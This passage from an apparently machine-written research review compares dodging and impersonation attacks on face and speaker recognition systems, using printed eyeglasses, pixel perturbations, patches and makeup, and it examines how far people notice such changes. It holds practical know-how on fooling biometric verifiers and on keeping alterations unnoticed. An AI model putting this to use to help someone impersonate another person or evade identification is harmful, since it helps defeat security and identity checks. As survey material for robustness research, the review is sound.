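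| Too many dimensions (Salvatore and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CLIP | Reducing the dimensions of the accepted set leaves attacks just as easy |

Some of the explanations may also apply to face networks, because these use similar building blocks and developers often train them to separate more people than there are numbers in the embedding, which is a condition for superposition. But a verifier compares two embeddings rather than choosing a class, and it is often used on people who weren't in its training data. A faint pattern that separates the people in the training data may not help with anyone else.

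For a verifier, the explanation based on noise also predicts separate distances for dodging and impersonation. Suppose noise with $\sigma=0.1$ makes the system reject 1% of noisy copies of Ana's photograph when she claims to be Ana, and accept one in a million when she claims to be Ben. If both boundaries were flat, she would need an $L_2$ perturbation of about 0.23 to dodge and about 0.48 to impersonate Ben. A stricter threshold that raised the rejections to 5% and cut the acceptances to one in 100 million would change these distances to about 0.16 and 0.56. Experimenters could check such predictions by measuring a face verifier's errors in noise and then searching for the smallest perturbation that achieves each goal.

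## Which goal is harder to reach in experiments?

Impersonation is usually harder than dodging when a system picks its answer from a list of people, and far harder when the attacker also can't inspect the system. Results for verification are mixed. In a white-box comparison of 15 face models, impersonation needed a smaller perturbation than dodging on all but one.

### Printed eyeglasses

Sharif and colleagues tested both goals in 2016 on three closed-set networks, which recognised 10, 143 and 2,622 people. They had full access to the networks' parameters. When they could change any pixel of the face in a digital photograph, they reached both goals every time against the largest network, for 20 attackers with three photographs each. The average change to a pixel on the face was 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. Because both success rates were 100%, the test can't show which goal was harder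 to reach.

When the attack changed only the pixels of a pair of eyeglass frames, about 6.5% of the image, dodging still succeeded every time on all three networks. Impersonation succeeded every time against the two smaller networks but in only 91.67% of attempts against the largest.

These were still digital tests, and a change of 1.7 steps rarely remains intact after being printed and photographed. When the team printed a perturbation and scanned it, the average error was 22.9 steps per pixel, about 13 times the size of the whole-face perturbation. Random errors tend to cancel out while the parts of a perturbation add up, but some of the errors are systematic. A printer can't reproduce certain colours and shifts others, and a camera tends to lose sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Altering a real face exactly as the perturbation requires would probably also be impossible. The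 frames that people wore therefore had strong, visible colours in a small area instead of faint changes everywhere.

Three authors wore the printed frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They took 30 to 50 photographs for each attack. The table shows the share of photographs that achieved the goal.

| Wearer | People the network knows | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a confidence threshold |
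|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | 10 | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C (larger frames) | 10 | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging succeeded at least as often as impersonation in every row. The impersonation rates vary widely because each one comes from a single wearer and one randomly chosen target. Two of the three impersonations against the network that recognizes 143 people worked in every photograph, so these results don't show that adding more people to a network makes impersonation harder.

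Wearer C reached 80% only with larger, more conspicuous frames that covered 10% of the image. With frames of the normal size, he never dodged the ten-person network, although digital frames had fooled it for all ten people. He was the only one of the three wearers with glasses in the training photographs, and the authors suspect that the network had come to associate glasses with him.

In the last column, the system names a person only if that person's probability is above 0.85 (for the ten-person network) or 0.90 (for the larger one). At these thresholds, the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine photographs. The thresholds eliminated the two weakest impersonations and nearly halved wearer A's success rate against the ten-person network.

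Sharif and colleagues don't report dodging rates with the 0.85 threshold, but the threshold could only help a dodger, because a match below it would no longer count as recognition. When wearer C tried to dodge the ten-person network, the network gave his true identity an average probability of only 0.35. Many of the photographs it still matched to him might therefore have fallen below the threshold.

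### The smallest change that fools a verifier

When both goals succeed every time, an experimenter can compare the size of the perturbation each one needs. Yang and colleagues did this for 15 face verifiers, using photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of 13,233 images of 5,749 people. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs.

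The next table gives results for seven of the models under a repeated gradient search. The perturbations are median $L_\infty$ norms, measured in brightness steps. The thresholds are converted from squared distances to cosine similarities, and "IR" marks models that share one architecture but differ in training objective.

| Model | Threshold | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation as a share of dodging |
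|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-IR | 0.46 | 1.41 | 0.92 | 65% |
| FaceNet | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 112% |
| SphereFace | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 87% |
| Softmax-IR | 0.34 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |
| ArcFace | 0.28 | 1.53 | 1.20 | 78% |
| CosFace-IR | 0.22 | 1.78 | 1.09 | 61% |
| ResNet50 | 0.19 | 1.59 | 1.05 | 66% |

Dodging needed a larger perturbation than impersonation for all of the 15 models except FaceNet, for which it needed a smaller one. These results held for all seven combinations of search method and norm that the experimenters used.

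Yang and colleagues conclude that impersonation is the harder goal, but their own white-box medians contradict this for every model except FaceNet. They may have been thinking of their black-box tests, in which they computed perturbations on one model and tried them on the others with a budget of 8 steps.

Loose thresholds probably explain much of the white-box result. At ArcFace's threshold of 0.28, the verifier accepts any embedding within about 73.5° of the template. If two strangers' embeddings are at a right angle, an impersonator has to rotate her embedding by only 16.5° to be accepted.

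The results mostly fit this explanation. On the ten models with thresholds below 0.29, impersonation needed 60% to 78% as much perturbation as dodging. On four of the five models with higher thresholds, it needed 83% to 112% as much. On the fifth, AM-IR, it needed only 65% as much, even though AM-IR has the highest threshold of all, a cosine of 0.46. But that threshold may not be strict for a model that gives fairly high scores to strangers.

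All these thresholds are also looser than those a security system might use. ArcFace's accuracy of 99.5% means 30 errors in 6,000 pairs, so its false match rate could be as high as 1%. A stricter threshold would make impersonation harder and dodging easier, which might change which goal is harder on some of the 14 models.

A model can also resist one goal better and the other worse than a similar model does. CosFace-IR and Softmax-IR share an architecture, but CosFace-IR's training forces a wider gap between people. Dodging CosFace-IR took a 7% larger perturbation than dodging Softmax-IR, while impersonation took a 23% smaller one. Yang and colleagues observe that such training helped against dodging but not much against impersonation. CosFace-IR's looser threshold may also explain part of the difference, since it would make dodging harder and impersonation easier.

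The search method also affects the size of the gap. On ResNet50, a single signed step needed a change of 2.64 brightness levels for dodging and 1.44 for impersonation. Repeated steps reduced these to 1.59 and 1.05, a larger improvement for dodging. These figures are mathematical minimums, but an ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels, so some of the smaller gaps could disappear when the attacker saves the picture.

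### Choosing from 100 people

Tong and colleagues tested closed-set identification in 2021, using five networks that each classified images as one of the same 100 people. They allowed changes anywhere in the image, up to a limit of 8/255. In the impersonation tests, they numbered the people and made each person's target the next one on the list. The targets were therefore arbitrary, and an attacker who could choose an easier one might do better.

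Impersonation was far harder than dodging when the attacker knew neither the network's architecture nor its training data and had to rely on transfer from other networks. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, both usually succeeded.

| Network | Full knowledge: dodging | Full knowledge: impersonation | No knowledge: dodging | No knowledge: impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 94% | 100% | 40% | 11% |
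| FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 83% | 23% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 100% | 100% | 87% | 18% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 99% | 87% | 87% | 13% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 96% | 96% | 81% | 14% |

In a closed-set system, a successful impersonation is also a successful dodge, yet in the top row impersonation reached 100% and dodging only 94%. The gap shows the limits of the dodging search, because an attack's success rate depends on the search as well as the system. If the two tests used the same photographs, the perturbations that achieved impersonation also stopped VGGFace from recognising every attacker, so the dodging search missed some perturbations that existed within the budget.

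Partial knowledge of the target model helped impersonation much more than dodging. Against the 18-layer ArcFace network, knowing the training data raised the impersonation rate from 18% to 25%, and knowing the architecture instead raised it to 69%. The dodging rate was already 87% without either, and rose to 92% with the training data and 97% with the architecture.

Tong and colleagues also simulated coloured eyeglass frames, stickers and face masks by changing only the areas these would cover in the digital photographs. Attackers with full knowledge of the recognition system used the face masks to dodge recognition in 99% or 100% of cases and to impersonate the target in 60% to 100%. Attackers with no knowledge of the system still dodged recognition in 26% to 30% of cases, but almost never impersonated the target.

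In the no-knowledge impersonation tests, none of the three accessories succeeded more than 2% of the time. An attack that picked a wrong name at random from the other 99 people would hit the target about 1% of the time, so these accessories gave an uninformed impersonator little or no control over which name the system returned. The whole-image perturbations gave some control, since their success rates of 11% to 23% are well above chance.

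The verification tests used pairs of photographs from LFW, with the threshold set at a false match rate of one in a thousand. When the attacker worked from a single network other than the target, dodging with most frames and stickers worked only about 20% of the time, and most accessory impersonations succeeded less than 10% of the time. Impersonation was again harder than dodging at this threshold without access to the target network, in contrast to the white-box results on the 15 verifiers.

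Which attack works better can also depend on the decision rule. When the attacker had no knowledge of VGGFace, the simulated glasses dodged the closed-set version 23% of the time and the verifier 79% of the time. The whole-image perturbation dodged the closed-set version 40% of the time and the verifier 26% of the time. A closed-set system fails only if someone else scores higher than the attacker, while a verifier fails once the attacker's own score drops below the threshold. The networks and photographs also differed between the tests, so the decision rule may not explain the whole difference.

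One perturbation can sometimes hide many people. The best simulated mask pattern let 91% of attackers dodge FaceNet when groups of 20 people shared a pattern. Tong and colleagues left open the equivalent problem for impersonation, which is to find one pattern that makes many different people match their targets.

### Impersonation that leaves the attacker recognisable

A verifier can accept an altered photograph as the victim while still accepting it as the attacker. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens by checking whether perturbations made for impersonation also stopped the verifier from recognizing the attacker. They tested seven attack methods on three face networks and two sets of photographs, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 10 brightness steps and a false match rate of one in a thousand.

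Between 48.5% and 99.8% of the altered photographs also dodged on the network used to compute the perturbation, but only 0% to 18.2% did on the other networks. The high rates on the source network make sense because a search that takes 200 steps within a fixed budget doesn't stop when it reaches the victim's threshold, so it can also move the embedding far from the attacker's template. The same perturbation usually moves the embedding less on an unseen network.

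In one set of results, at least about 60% of the photographs that matched the victim must also have still matched the attacker. Perturbations computed on a small network called MobileFace were tested on two unseen networks. On average, 25.6% of the photographs matched the victim, and 10.2% no longer matched the attacker (2.2% on one network and 18.2% on the other). Even if every photograph that stopped matching the attacker had matched the victim, 15.4% of all the photographs would have matched both people.

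When Zhou and colleagues searched for both goals together, the dodging rates on the two networks rose to 3.9% and 26.5%. Reassigning the least important parts of the perturbation to dodging raised them further, to 5.4% and 32.5%. Impersonation also rose slightly, to 26.3%, so better dodging didn't require worse impersonation here. However, they report that the goals conflict when a search gives one of them more weight.

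These figures don't show that dodging is harder to transfer than impersonation, because the original perturbations were designed for only one goal. An attacker trying to avoid recognition would use a search designed for dodging.

*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) shows a similar partial success with a visible patch. Re-identification means recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. The patch generator is designed to raise the picture's similarity to a target and lower its similarity to the person shown. The table gives the average similarities as percentages.

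| Network and image | Same person | Target | Random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, no patch | 75% | 18% | 20% |
| FaceNet, patch | 69% | 48% | 22% |
| ResNet50, no patch | 85% | 66% | 68% |
| ResNet50, patch | 76% | 77% | 66% |

On FaceNet, the patch raised the average similarity to the target by 30 points but lowered the similarity to the real person by only 6. On average, the picture still resembled the real person more than the target, so a search for the closest match would usually still find the right person. But a verifier with a 40% threshold would accept a picture with these average scores as either person.

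The patch raised similarity to the target by only 11 points on ResNet50, yet the reported impersonation rate was 54%, twice the 27% on FaceNet. On ResNet50, similarity to the target had started at 66%, much closer to the real person's 85%, and even a random person scored 68%. The higher success rate therefore doesn't mean the patch changed the embedding more.

Claudel and colleagues also tested dodging, but their figures can't be compared with those for impersonation, because the dodging tests used pictures of pedestrians and measured the result by mean average precision. This measure summarises how high searches rank the correct pictures. If the gallery contains three pictures of the right person and a search ranks them 1st, 2nd and 5th, the shares of correct results up to those places are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which average 0.87. If it ranks them 10th, 20th and 30th, the average is only 0.10.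 Mean average precision is the mean of these averages over all searches.

The patch cut the score from 90% to 0.4% on the network used to train the generator, and from 72% to 0.4% on an unseen network. With a random patch, the scores on the two networks were still 75% and 68%, so the large drop didn't come merely from covering part of the picture. A more natural-looking patch reduced the score on the unseen network to 43%, but the top result was still correct in 87% of searches. An operator who looks only at the top result would consider this patch a failure, although it pushed many correct pictures down the list.

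### What counts as success

Comparisons like these are uncommon. *Phantom* (2026) notes that most adversarial makeup attacks aim at impersonation, and names only one that addresses both goals. Comparing the goals therefore often requires combining figures from different experiments, which may have counted success differently.

Success rates can overstate an attack's effect because some unaltered photographs already produce the result the attacker wants. In the impersonation tests of *Adv-TGD* (2026), between 0.8% and 13.6% of unaltered photographs counted as successes, depending on the network and the set of photographs. Suppose an attack scores 30% where the starting rate was 13.6%. If all the photographs that matched at first still match, the attack has produced new matches for only 16.4 in every 100 photographs, or 19% of the photographs that didn't match before. Dodging rates have the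 same problem. Tong and colleagues define success in their closed-set dodging tests as any failure to recognise the person, so their rates include photographs that the network would have got wrong anyway.

A looser match threshold makes impersonation easier and evasion harder. *DiffAttack* (2026) sets its thresholds at a false match rate of one in a hundred, ten times the rate used in the verification tests by Tong, Zhou and their colleagues. A table combining results from all three works could therefore make impersonation look easier than it is at a single false match rate.

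The number of attempts also matters. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* compares its attack with an impostor who presents ordinary photographs of other people. With $Q$ attempts, the chance that at least one matches is at most about $Q$ times the false match rate, so 30 attempts at a rate of one in a thousand have at most about a 3% chance of success. According to the paper, no earlier master-face attack had done better than this impostor under the same conditions.

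Repeated attempts help an impersonator but usually harm a dodger. A person trying to unlock a door needs one success, while a person avoiding a surveillance camera may need to escape recognition in every frame. In the eyeglass tests, wearer C impersonated his target in 16.13% of photographs when there was no confidence threshold. If attempts were independent, five would give him a 59% chance of at least one success:

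$$1-(1-0.1613)^5\approx0.59$$

Wearer B dodged the same network in 97.22% of photographs. At that rate, the chance that she would escape recognition in all of 30 independent frames is $0.9722^{30}$, or about 43%. Real frames of one person resemble one another, so these exact probabilities are unlikely to hold. But a dodging rate of 97% per frame can be too low to hide someone from a camera, while an impersonation rate of 16% can be enough to get through a door that allows several attempts.

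Commercial services are vulnerable too. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) reports over 93% impersonation success at one service's default threshold, and *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reports up to 63.5% at high-security thresholds. However, both studies used newly generated faces rather than small changes to a photograph.

### Voices, fingerprints and irises

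None of these side-by-side comparisons covers voices, fingerprints or irises. Speaker recognition results are especially hard to compare across papers because the papers define an untargeted attack differently.

The usual measures of speaker recognition also don't always show which goal an attack achieved. Lan and colleagues list the equal error rate among the indirect measures of an attack's effectiveness. It is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Suppose an attack raises it from 2% to 30%. The attack may have lowered genuine speakers' scores or raised impostors' scores, and the equal error rate doesn't show which. To find out, an experimenter would need to keep the original threshold and report how the false match and false non-match rates each changed.

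Transmission can damage perturbations in audio, just as printing and scanning can damage those in images. Lan and colleagues rank attacks by the route the recording takes to the system. Submitting an audio file directly is easiest because the perturbation stays intact. Playing the recording through a loudspeaker is harder because it adds background noise and echoes and weakens the signal. A telephone call is harder still because the network also compresses the sound. The ranking covers attacks in general, so it doesn't show whether these distortions hinder impersonation more than dodging.

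The angle rule should hold for any verifier that compares embeddings by cosine similarity, including one for voices. If so, which goal is harder would again depend partly on the threshold and on how similar the two speakers are. Many fingerprint systems instead compare the positions where ridges end or divide, so the rule may not apply to them. An experimenter could settle the white-box question for voices by taking the test that was run on the 15 face models, repeating it with voice recordings, and finding the smallest perturbation that achieves each goal at a fixed threshold.

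## Why do people not notice the changes?

An attacker who can inspect a face verifier often needs to change each pixel by only one or two of the 255 brightness steps. Most people would miss that because the eye needs a minimum amount of contrast and the detail already in a photograph hides small changes. Perturbations meant to transfer to an unseen system are larger. Face experiments have allowed changes of 8, 10 or 16 steps. In a test on bird photographs, people who were looking for changes of 8 steps usually found them. "People don't notice" can also mean several things, and researchers sometimes test one and claim another.

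### Four claims about what people notice

| Claim | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | People can't tell the altered picture from the original when they compare the two | Show both and ask whether they are the same |
| Unnoticed | People who see only the altered picture don't spot the change | Show one picture and ask whether someone has altered it |
| Inconspicuous | People see the change but think it innocent | Show the picture without mentioning attacks and ask whether anything looks suspicious |
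| Identity-preserving | People still see the same person | Ask who it is, or whether two photographs show one person |

People who see only the altered picture won't spot an imperceptible change, and they will recognise the same person. A change doesn't have to be imperceptible to avoid suspicion, though. Anyone can see glasses with a garish printed pattern, but a guard may just think they are ugly and still recognise the wearer.

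Which claim matters depends on who is looking. An official who checks an uploaded passport photograph has no unaltered copy to compare it with, so the attacker only needs the change to go unnoticed. Someone who alters her holiday photographs to keep strangers from looking her up needs her friends to recognise her, and may not mind if they notice a filter. When a phone unlocks itself, no person checks the image. None of the four claims covers whether a change that people miss could still influence their choices.

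### How much contrast does the eye need?

The eye responds to differences in light relative to the surroundings, so the first step is to convert a pixel change into contrast. A screen's light output isn't proportional to the pixel value $v$. It roughly follows $(v/255)^{2.2}$, and the exponent is called the display's gamma. Suppose an attacker takes a plain grey area with the value 128, raises every other column of pixels by two steps and lowers the columns in between by two. The light levels become 0.2271 and 0.2120 of the screen's maximum, and the contrast is

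$$\frac{0.2271-0.2120}{0.2271+0.2120}\approx 3.4\%$$

Whether a viewer can see stripes of 3.4% contrast depends on how fine they look, which vision scientists measure in cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of the field of view. An image 224 pixels wide fits 112 pairs of one-pixel stripes. If the image is about 5 cm wide and the viewer sits half a metre away, it spans about 6° of the field of view, so the stripes have 112/6, or about 19, cycles per degree. If the viewer enlarges the image to span 24°, the same stripes have about 4.7 cycles per degree.

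People see stripes best at a few cycles per degree. For a viewer with good sight and a bright screen, the lowest visible contrast is typically below 1% at those frequencies and rises to a few per cent at around 19 cycles per degree. These figures are approximate because thresholds vary with the person, the screen and the size of the pattern. At 3.4% contrast, the stripes are close to the limit of visibility at normal size and several times above it after enlargement. A claim that a perturbation is invisible should therefore state the viewing distance. The enlargement also has to keep the pixels sharp, since software that blends neighbouring pixels would smooth away much of the pattern.

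A real perturbation mixes coarse and fine patterns. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels already has 4.7 cycles per degree at normal size, so a perturbation with much of its strength in such patterns is easier to see without enlargement.

### Texture, brightness and colour

A change that would show on a smooth cheek can disappear in a beard. This effect is called masking. A pattern that is already there raises the contrast a new pattern needs before anyone sees it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses a model of this effect to hide marks in images. The model permits larger changes where neighbouring pixels already differ strongly, and accounts for the eye's lower sensitivity against dark backgrounds. Engineers originally developed such models for image compression, according to *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), which uses them to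 limit the changes an attack makes.

*GreedyFool* (2020) gives a formula for the smallest visible change on a background of a given brightness. The result is 20 steps on black, 3 near mid-grey and 6 on white. If the formula is right, an attacker could change black hair far more than mid-grey skin before anyone noticed. But the formula has no term for viewing distance, so the two-step stripes would count as invisible at both sizes, although enlarging them makes them much easier to see.

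In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) directly measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the perturbation one notch at a time, stopping when the picture looked just noticeably different. Participants could return to the original at any point, so this was a test of imperceptibility. The experimenters recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed every attention check, in which a picture suddenly turned noisy at the twentieth notch.

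There were ten kinds of perturbation. Two came from gradient attacks on an image classifier, and the other eight moved chosen pixel values towards mid-grey. Three comparisons show how much the location and colour of a change matter:

- On the cat, participants noticed 288 altered red values at a median of 62 steps when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 steps when they were around the eyes.
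- On the panda, changing only the red value of 288 scattered pixels took a median of 57.5 steps to notice. Changing all three colour values of 96 pixels, which alters the same number of values, took 31.
- Also on the panda, participants noticed a changed square in the middle at an average of 6.5 steps, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.9. The whole picture had almost nine times as many altered values, but the square had a visible edge.

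The colour result makes sense because red supplies only about a fifth of the light in a grey pixel on a standard screen, so changing red alone affects brightness less than changing all three colours. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (2020) also stresses that brightness matters more than colour to human vision, and uses such ideas to make attacks less visible. It cautions that new models of this kind would first need testing on people.

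The result for the eyes may matter most for biometrics. Observers are also likely to look at the eyes in a photograph of a person, so they may be more attentive to an attacker's changes there than a test on scattered pixels would suggest.

### How many brightness steps do people notice?

In the same experiment, participants noticed the signed-step attack on the panda when it had changed each value by about 4 steps (the median total change divided by the number of values).

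*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested whether people notice changes without seeing the original for comparison. 330 people each viewed 50 bird photographs, one at a time, and judged whether each had been perturbed. Beforehand, they saw examples, including one with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and one with 8/255. They did poorly on the smallest perturbations, but spotted most of those at 4/255 and above, and more than 80% at 8/255.

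These conditions made the changes easier to detect. The participants knew what to look for, and each set of 50 pictures contained five versions of each of ten birds, so they could compare versions from memory. Four out of five pictures were altered, so anyone inclined to answer "perturbed" would also have scored well on the altered ones. A person scrolling through photographs would probably notice less.

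Authors who judge their own pictures can be more forgiving about what counts as visible. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reported that a signed-step perturbation became visible at about 15 steps, nearly four times the panda figure. A different attack, which concentrated its changes in fewer places, became visible when its largest change reached 100 steps. The average change per pixel was about 15 steps in both cases, so the largest change was a poor guide to what the authors saw.

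If these results carry over to faces, people would miss most of the white-box perturbations that fooled the 15 face verifiers, but someone looking for changes would often notice the larger ones used in transfer tests. An attacker without access to the system would therefore be more likely to be noticed. The comparison is rough because a face photograph may be larger or smoother than these animal pictures.

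### Masking in hearing

A loud sound can make a fainter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, which is why people can't hear a conversation when a train passes. Audio engineers call this frequency masking, and they can calculate how faint a sound must be to go unheard.

The calculation splits a recording into short frames and finds the loud peaks in each. At any frequency, the combined threshold is

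$$T=10\log_{10}\Big(10^{q/10}+\sum_j 10^{m_j/10}\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the faintest level that people can hear in silence, and $m_j$ is the threshold that the $j$-th peak would set on its own, all in decibels. Suppose people can hear a tone at 10 decibels in silence, and two peaks in a voice would each set a threshold of 30. The combined threshold is $10\log_{10}(10+1000+1000)$, or about 33 decibels. A listener would easily hear a 30-decibel tone in a quiet room, but not while the person is speaking. The masking mostly disappears in the pauses between words, so a perturbation is easier to hear there, just as one is easier to see on a smooth cheek.

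Wang, Guo and Xie (2020), in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition*, used the masking threshold in a white-box attack on a system that identifies speakers. They first searched for a perturbation with a small $L_\infty$ norm, then continued the search, penalizing only the parts of the perturbation above the threshold. The targeted success rate rose from 71.3–73.8% to 93.8–98.5%, depending on the sexes of the speaker and the target. The second search could put more energy into the perturbation, but its extra steps may also have contributed to the increase.

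Listeners usually judged the masked recordings to be closer to the original voice than the others, even though the masked ones scored slightly worse on two standard measures of sound quality. Thirty people heard 20 pairs of altered recordings and judged which recording in each pair sounded more like the original voice. They chose the masked version 68.67% of the time and the other version 11.33% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining 20%.

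The title calls the perturbations inaudible, but this test can't show that. A listener could hear noise in both recordings and find one less noisy. To test inaudibility, an experimenter would play the original and the altered recording, then play one of them again and ask which it was. If listeners were right about half the time, they would be guessing.

Wang and colleagues also altered 1,000 six-second clips of classical music, and the system identified 91.5% of them as the chosen speaker. A listener hears music, which has almost nothing to do with the system's output.

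### Do the norms match what people see?

A change with a smaller $L_2$ norm can be easier to notice. In an aligned face image of 37,632 values, brightening the whole picture by 10 steps gives a norm of $10\sqrt{37{,}632}$, or about 1,940. Drawing a dark mole on a cheek, by lowering nine pixels by 120 steps in all three colours, gives $120\sqrt{27}$, or about 620. A friend would notice the mole but probably not the brightening.

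A useful norm would be small when, and only when, a picture looks like the original. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity. By their argument, a picture can look like the original despite a large perturbation, or look different despite a small one.

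A change doesn't need a small norm for a picture to look much the same to people. In one example, a small photograph of a dog was slightly shifted and turned. It still looked like the same dog, but a network classified it as a cat. In this and a similar example, at least 3,010 of the image's 3,072 values changed, and the largest change was at least 87% of the full brightness range.

Three online studies with a total of 399 people were designed to show that a small norm isn't sufficient. One study had 201 participants and the other two had 99 each. Every participant labelled 25 small pictures by choosing from ten categories. One group saw the originals, one saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and one saw pictures altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The table shows how often participants gave the correct label.

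| Pictures and size of change | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, about 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Small photographs, $L_2$ norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Small photographs, $L_\infty$ norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited each image by hand, changing an average of about 35 of its 784 pixels, enough to turn a 3 into an 8 by closing its open side. Participants were confident in their wrong answers, at 4.19 on a five-point scale compared with 4.47 for the original images.

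The budgets in the two photograph studies were large by the standards of attacks on faces. On a scale from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, and at that size even the pictures made to fool only the network confused some people. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might guarantee similarity. They also point out that their result shows that the norm by itself can't guarantee that the changes are invisible, not that the changes in published adversarial examples are visible.

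Sen and colleagues object that people notice a change in a normal-sized photograph long before they change their minds about what it shows. Labelling a picture therefore tests whether the change alters what people see in it, or who they see if it shows a face, while the arrow-key experiment tests whether they can detect any difference.

The arrow-key results also rule out a whole family of norms. An $L_p$ norm raises the size of each change to the power $p$, adds up the results and takes the $p$-th root. If a perturbation changes $s$ values by $a$ steps each, its norm is

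$$\|r\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{s}a^p\Big)^{1/p}=a\,s^{1/p}$$

On the cat, participants noticed changes to 288 red values at far fewer steps when the values were around the eyes than when they were scattered. No choice of $p$ can explain this difference. The norm does not depend on where the changed pixels are, so two perturbations that change the same number of values should become noticeable at the same $a$.

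Some norms still match human perception better than others. The $L_3$ norm varied least across the pictures that participants called just noticeably different, though it still varied considerably. Experimenters rarely use it. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms. About half of the 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

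### Measures designed to match human vision

Researchers also use measures that compare more than individual pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and equals 1 for identical pictures. Using the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, Sharif and colleagues replaced the face in a photograph of one with the face of the other. The SSIM between the original and the altered photograph was 0.95. When they instead added random noise to the original, the person was still plainly recognisable, but the SSIM was only 0.87. A high SSIM therefore doesn't establish that a picture still shows the same person.

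A newer measure, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), passes both pictures through a neural network and compares the activations they produce. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of scaled activations from all the layers for picture $x$, the distance between two pictures is $\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested LPIPS on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another picture for a second, then said whether the two pictures were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants also saw pairs of identical pictures and called only 4.1% of those different, so few of the reported differences were likely to be guesses.

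The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated strongly with how often people noticed it ($r=0.94$). LPIPS also did better than the $L_2$ norm, even with an untrained network. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks. If people notice 20% of the pictures from one attack and 60% from another, LPIPS could rank the two attacks correctly and still fail to identify which pictures within each attack people notice. An attacker who relies on LPIPS for one passport photograph needs it to be accurate for individual pictures.

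In the arrow-key experiment, Sen and colleagues measured distances in only the last hidden layer of an image classifier, and these distances matched people's judgements poorly. For the macaw, pictures that people found just noticeably different were a median of 1.8 apart when the change was scattered red dots, but 13.6 apart when it came from a gradient attack on the same classifier. This difference is to be expected, because the attack searches for small pixel changes that have a large effect on the network. Laidlaw and colleagues used several layers and found that AlexNet, a different and older network, matched people's judgements best. A network-based measure is probably least reliable when the attack targets the network used for measuring, or a very similar one.

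### From faint noise to visible, natural-looking changes

Many newer attacks on face recognition make changes that anyone could see by comparing the picture with the original, but they rely on people accepting those changes as makeup, lighting or photo editing. *Adv-TGD* traces this development from pixel noise and printed glasses, through makeup, to edits by image-generating models. It argues that the earlier attacks often left visible flaws that made the pictures unsuitable for sharing.

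Attackers also have technical reasons to move from faint noise to makeup. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) note in *SCOOTER* that ordinary image processing can smooth away faint noise, and that developers can train models to resist perturbations within a norm budget. Makeup changes larger areas and is not limited to such a budget.

The quality figures for these newer attacks need careful reading. *Adv-TGD* supports its claim to be imperceptible with three automatic measures, one of which is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 255,

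$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS change}}$$

where the RMS change is the square root of the average squared change. Its PSNR of 28.18 decibels corresponds to a change of about 10 steps, compared with about 5.6 for an older noise-based attack with 33.21 decibels. The newer attack thus changes the pixels more, while its SSIM is higher, at 0.981 against 0.924. The third measure, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the altered pictures as a group with real photographs as a group, so it says little about whether any one of them still looks like its original.

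None of the three measures shows whether an edit preserves the person's identity. Most of the perturbation's strength is in coarse and medium-sized patterns, which *Adv-TGD* links to features such as the shape of the jaw and the depth of the face. People may use the same features to recognise someone. If an edit makes the jaw more like the victim's, people might start to see a resemblance too. The SSIM score could still stay high, since even a swapped face scored 0.95.

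Some tools don't try to hide the change. *AuraMask* (2026) observes that almost all earlier privacy tools tried to make imperceptible changes, usually by keeping a measure such as LPIPS low. It proposes filters that people might choose because they like the effect. *Adversarial Camouflage* goes further, with broad stripes and chevrons painted across the face. It uses 1,120 photographs of 20 wearers to test whether recognition models fail, but doesn't test what a passer-by would think. Bold stripes would presumably draw attention in a street where few people wear them.

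### Have researchers asked people?

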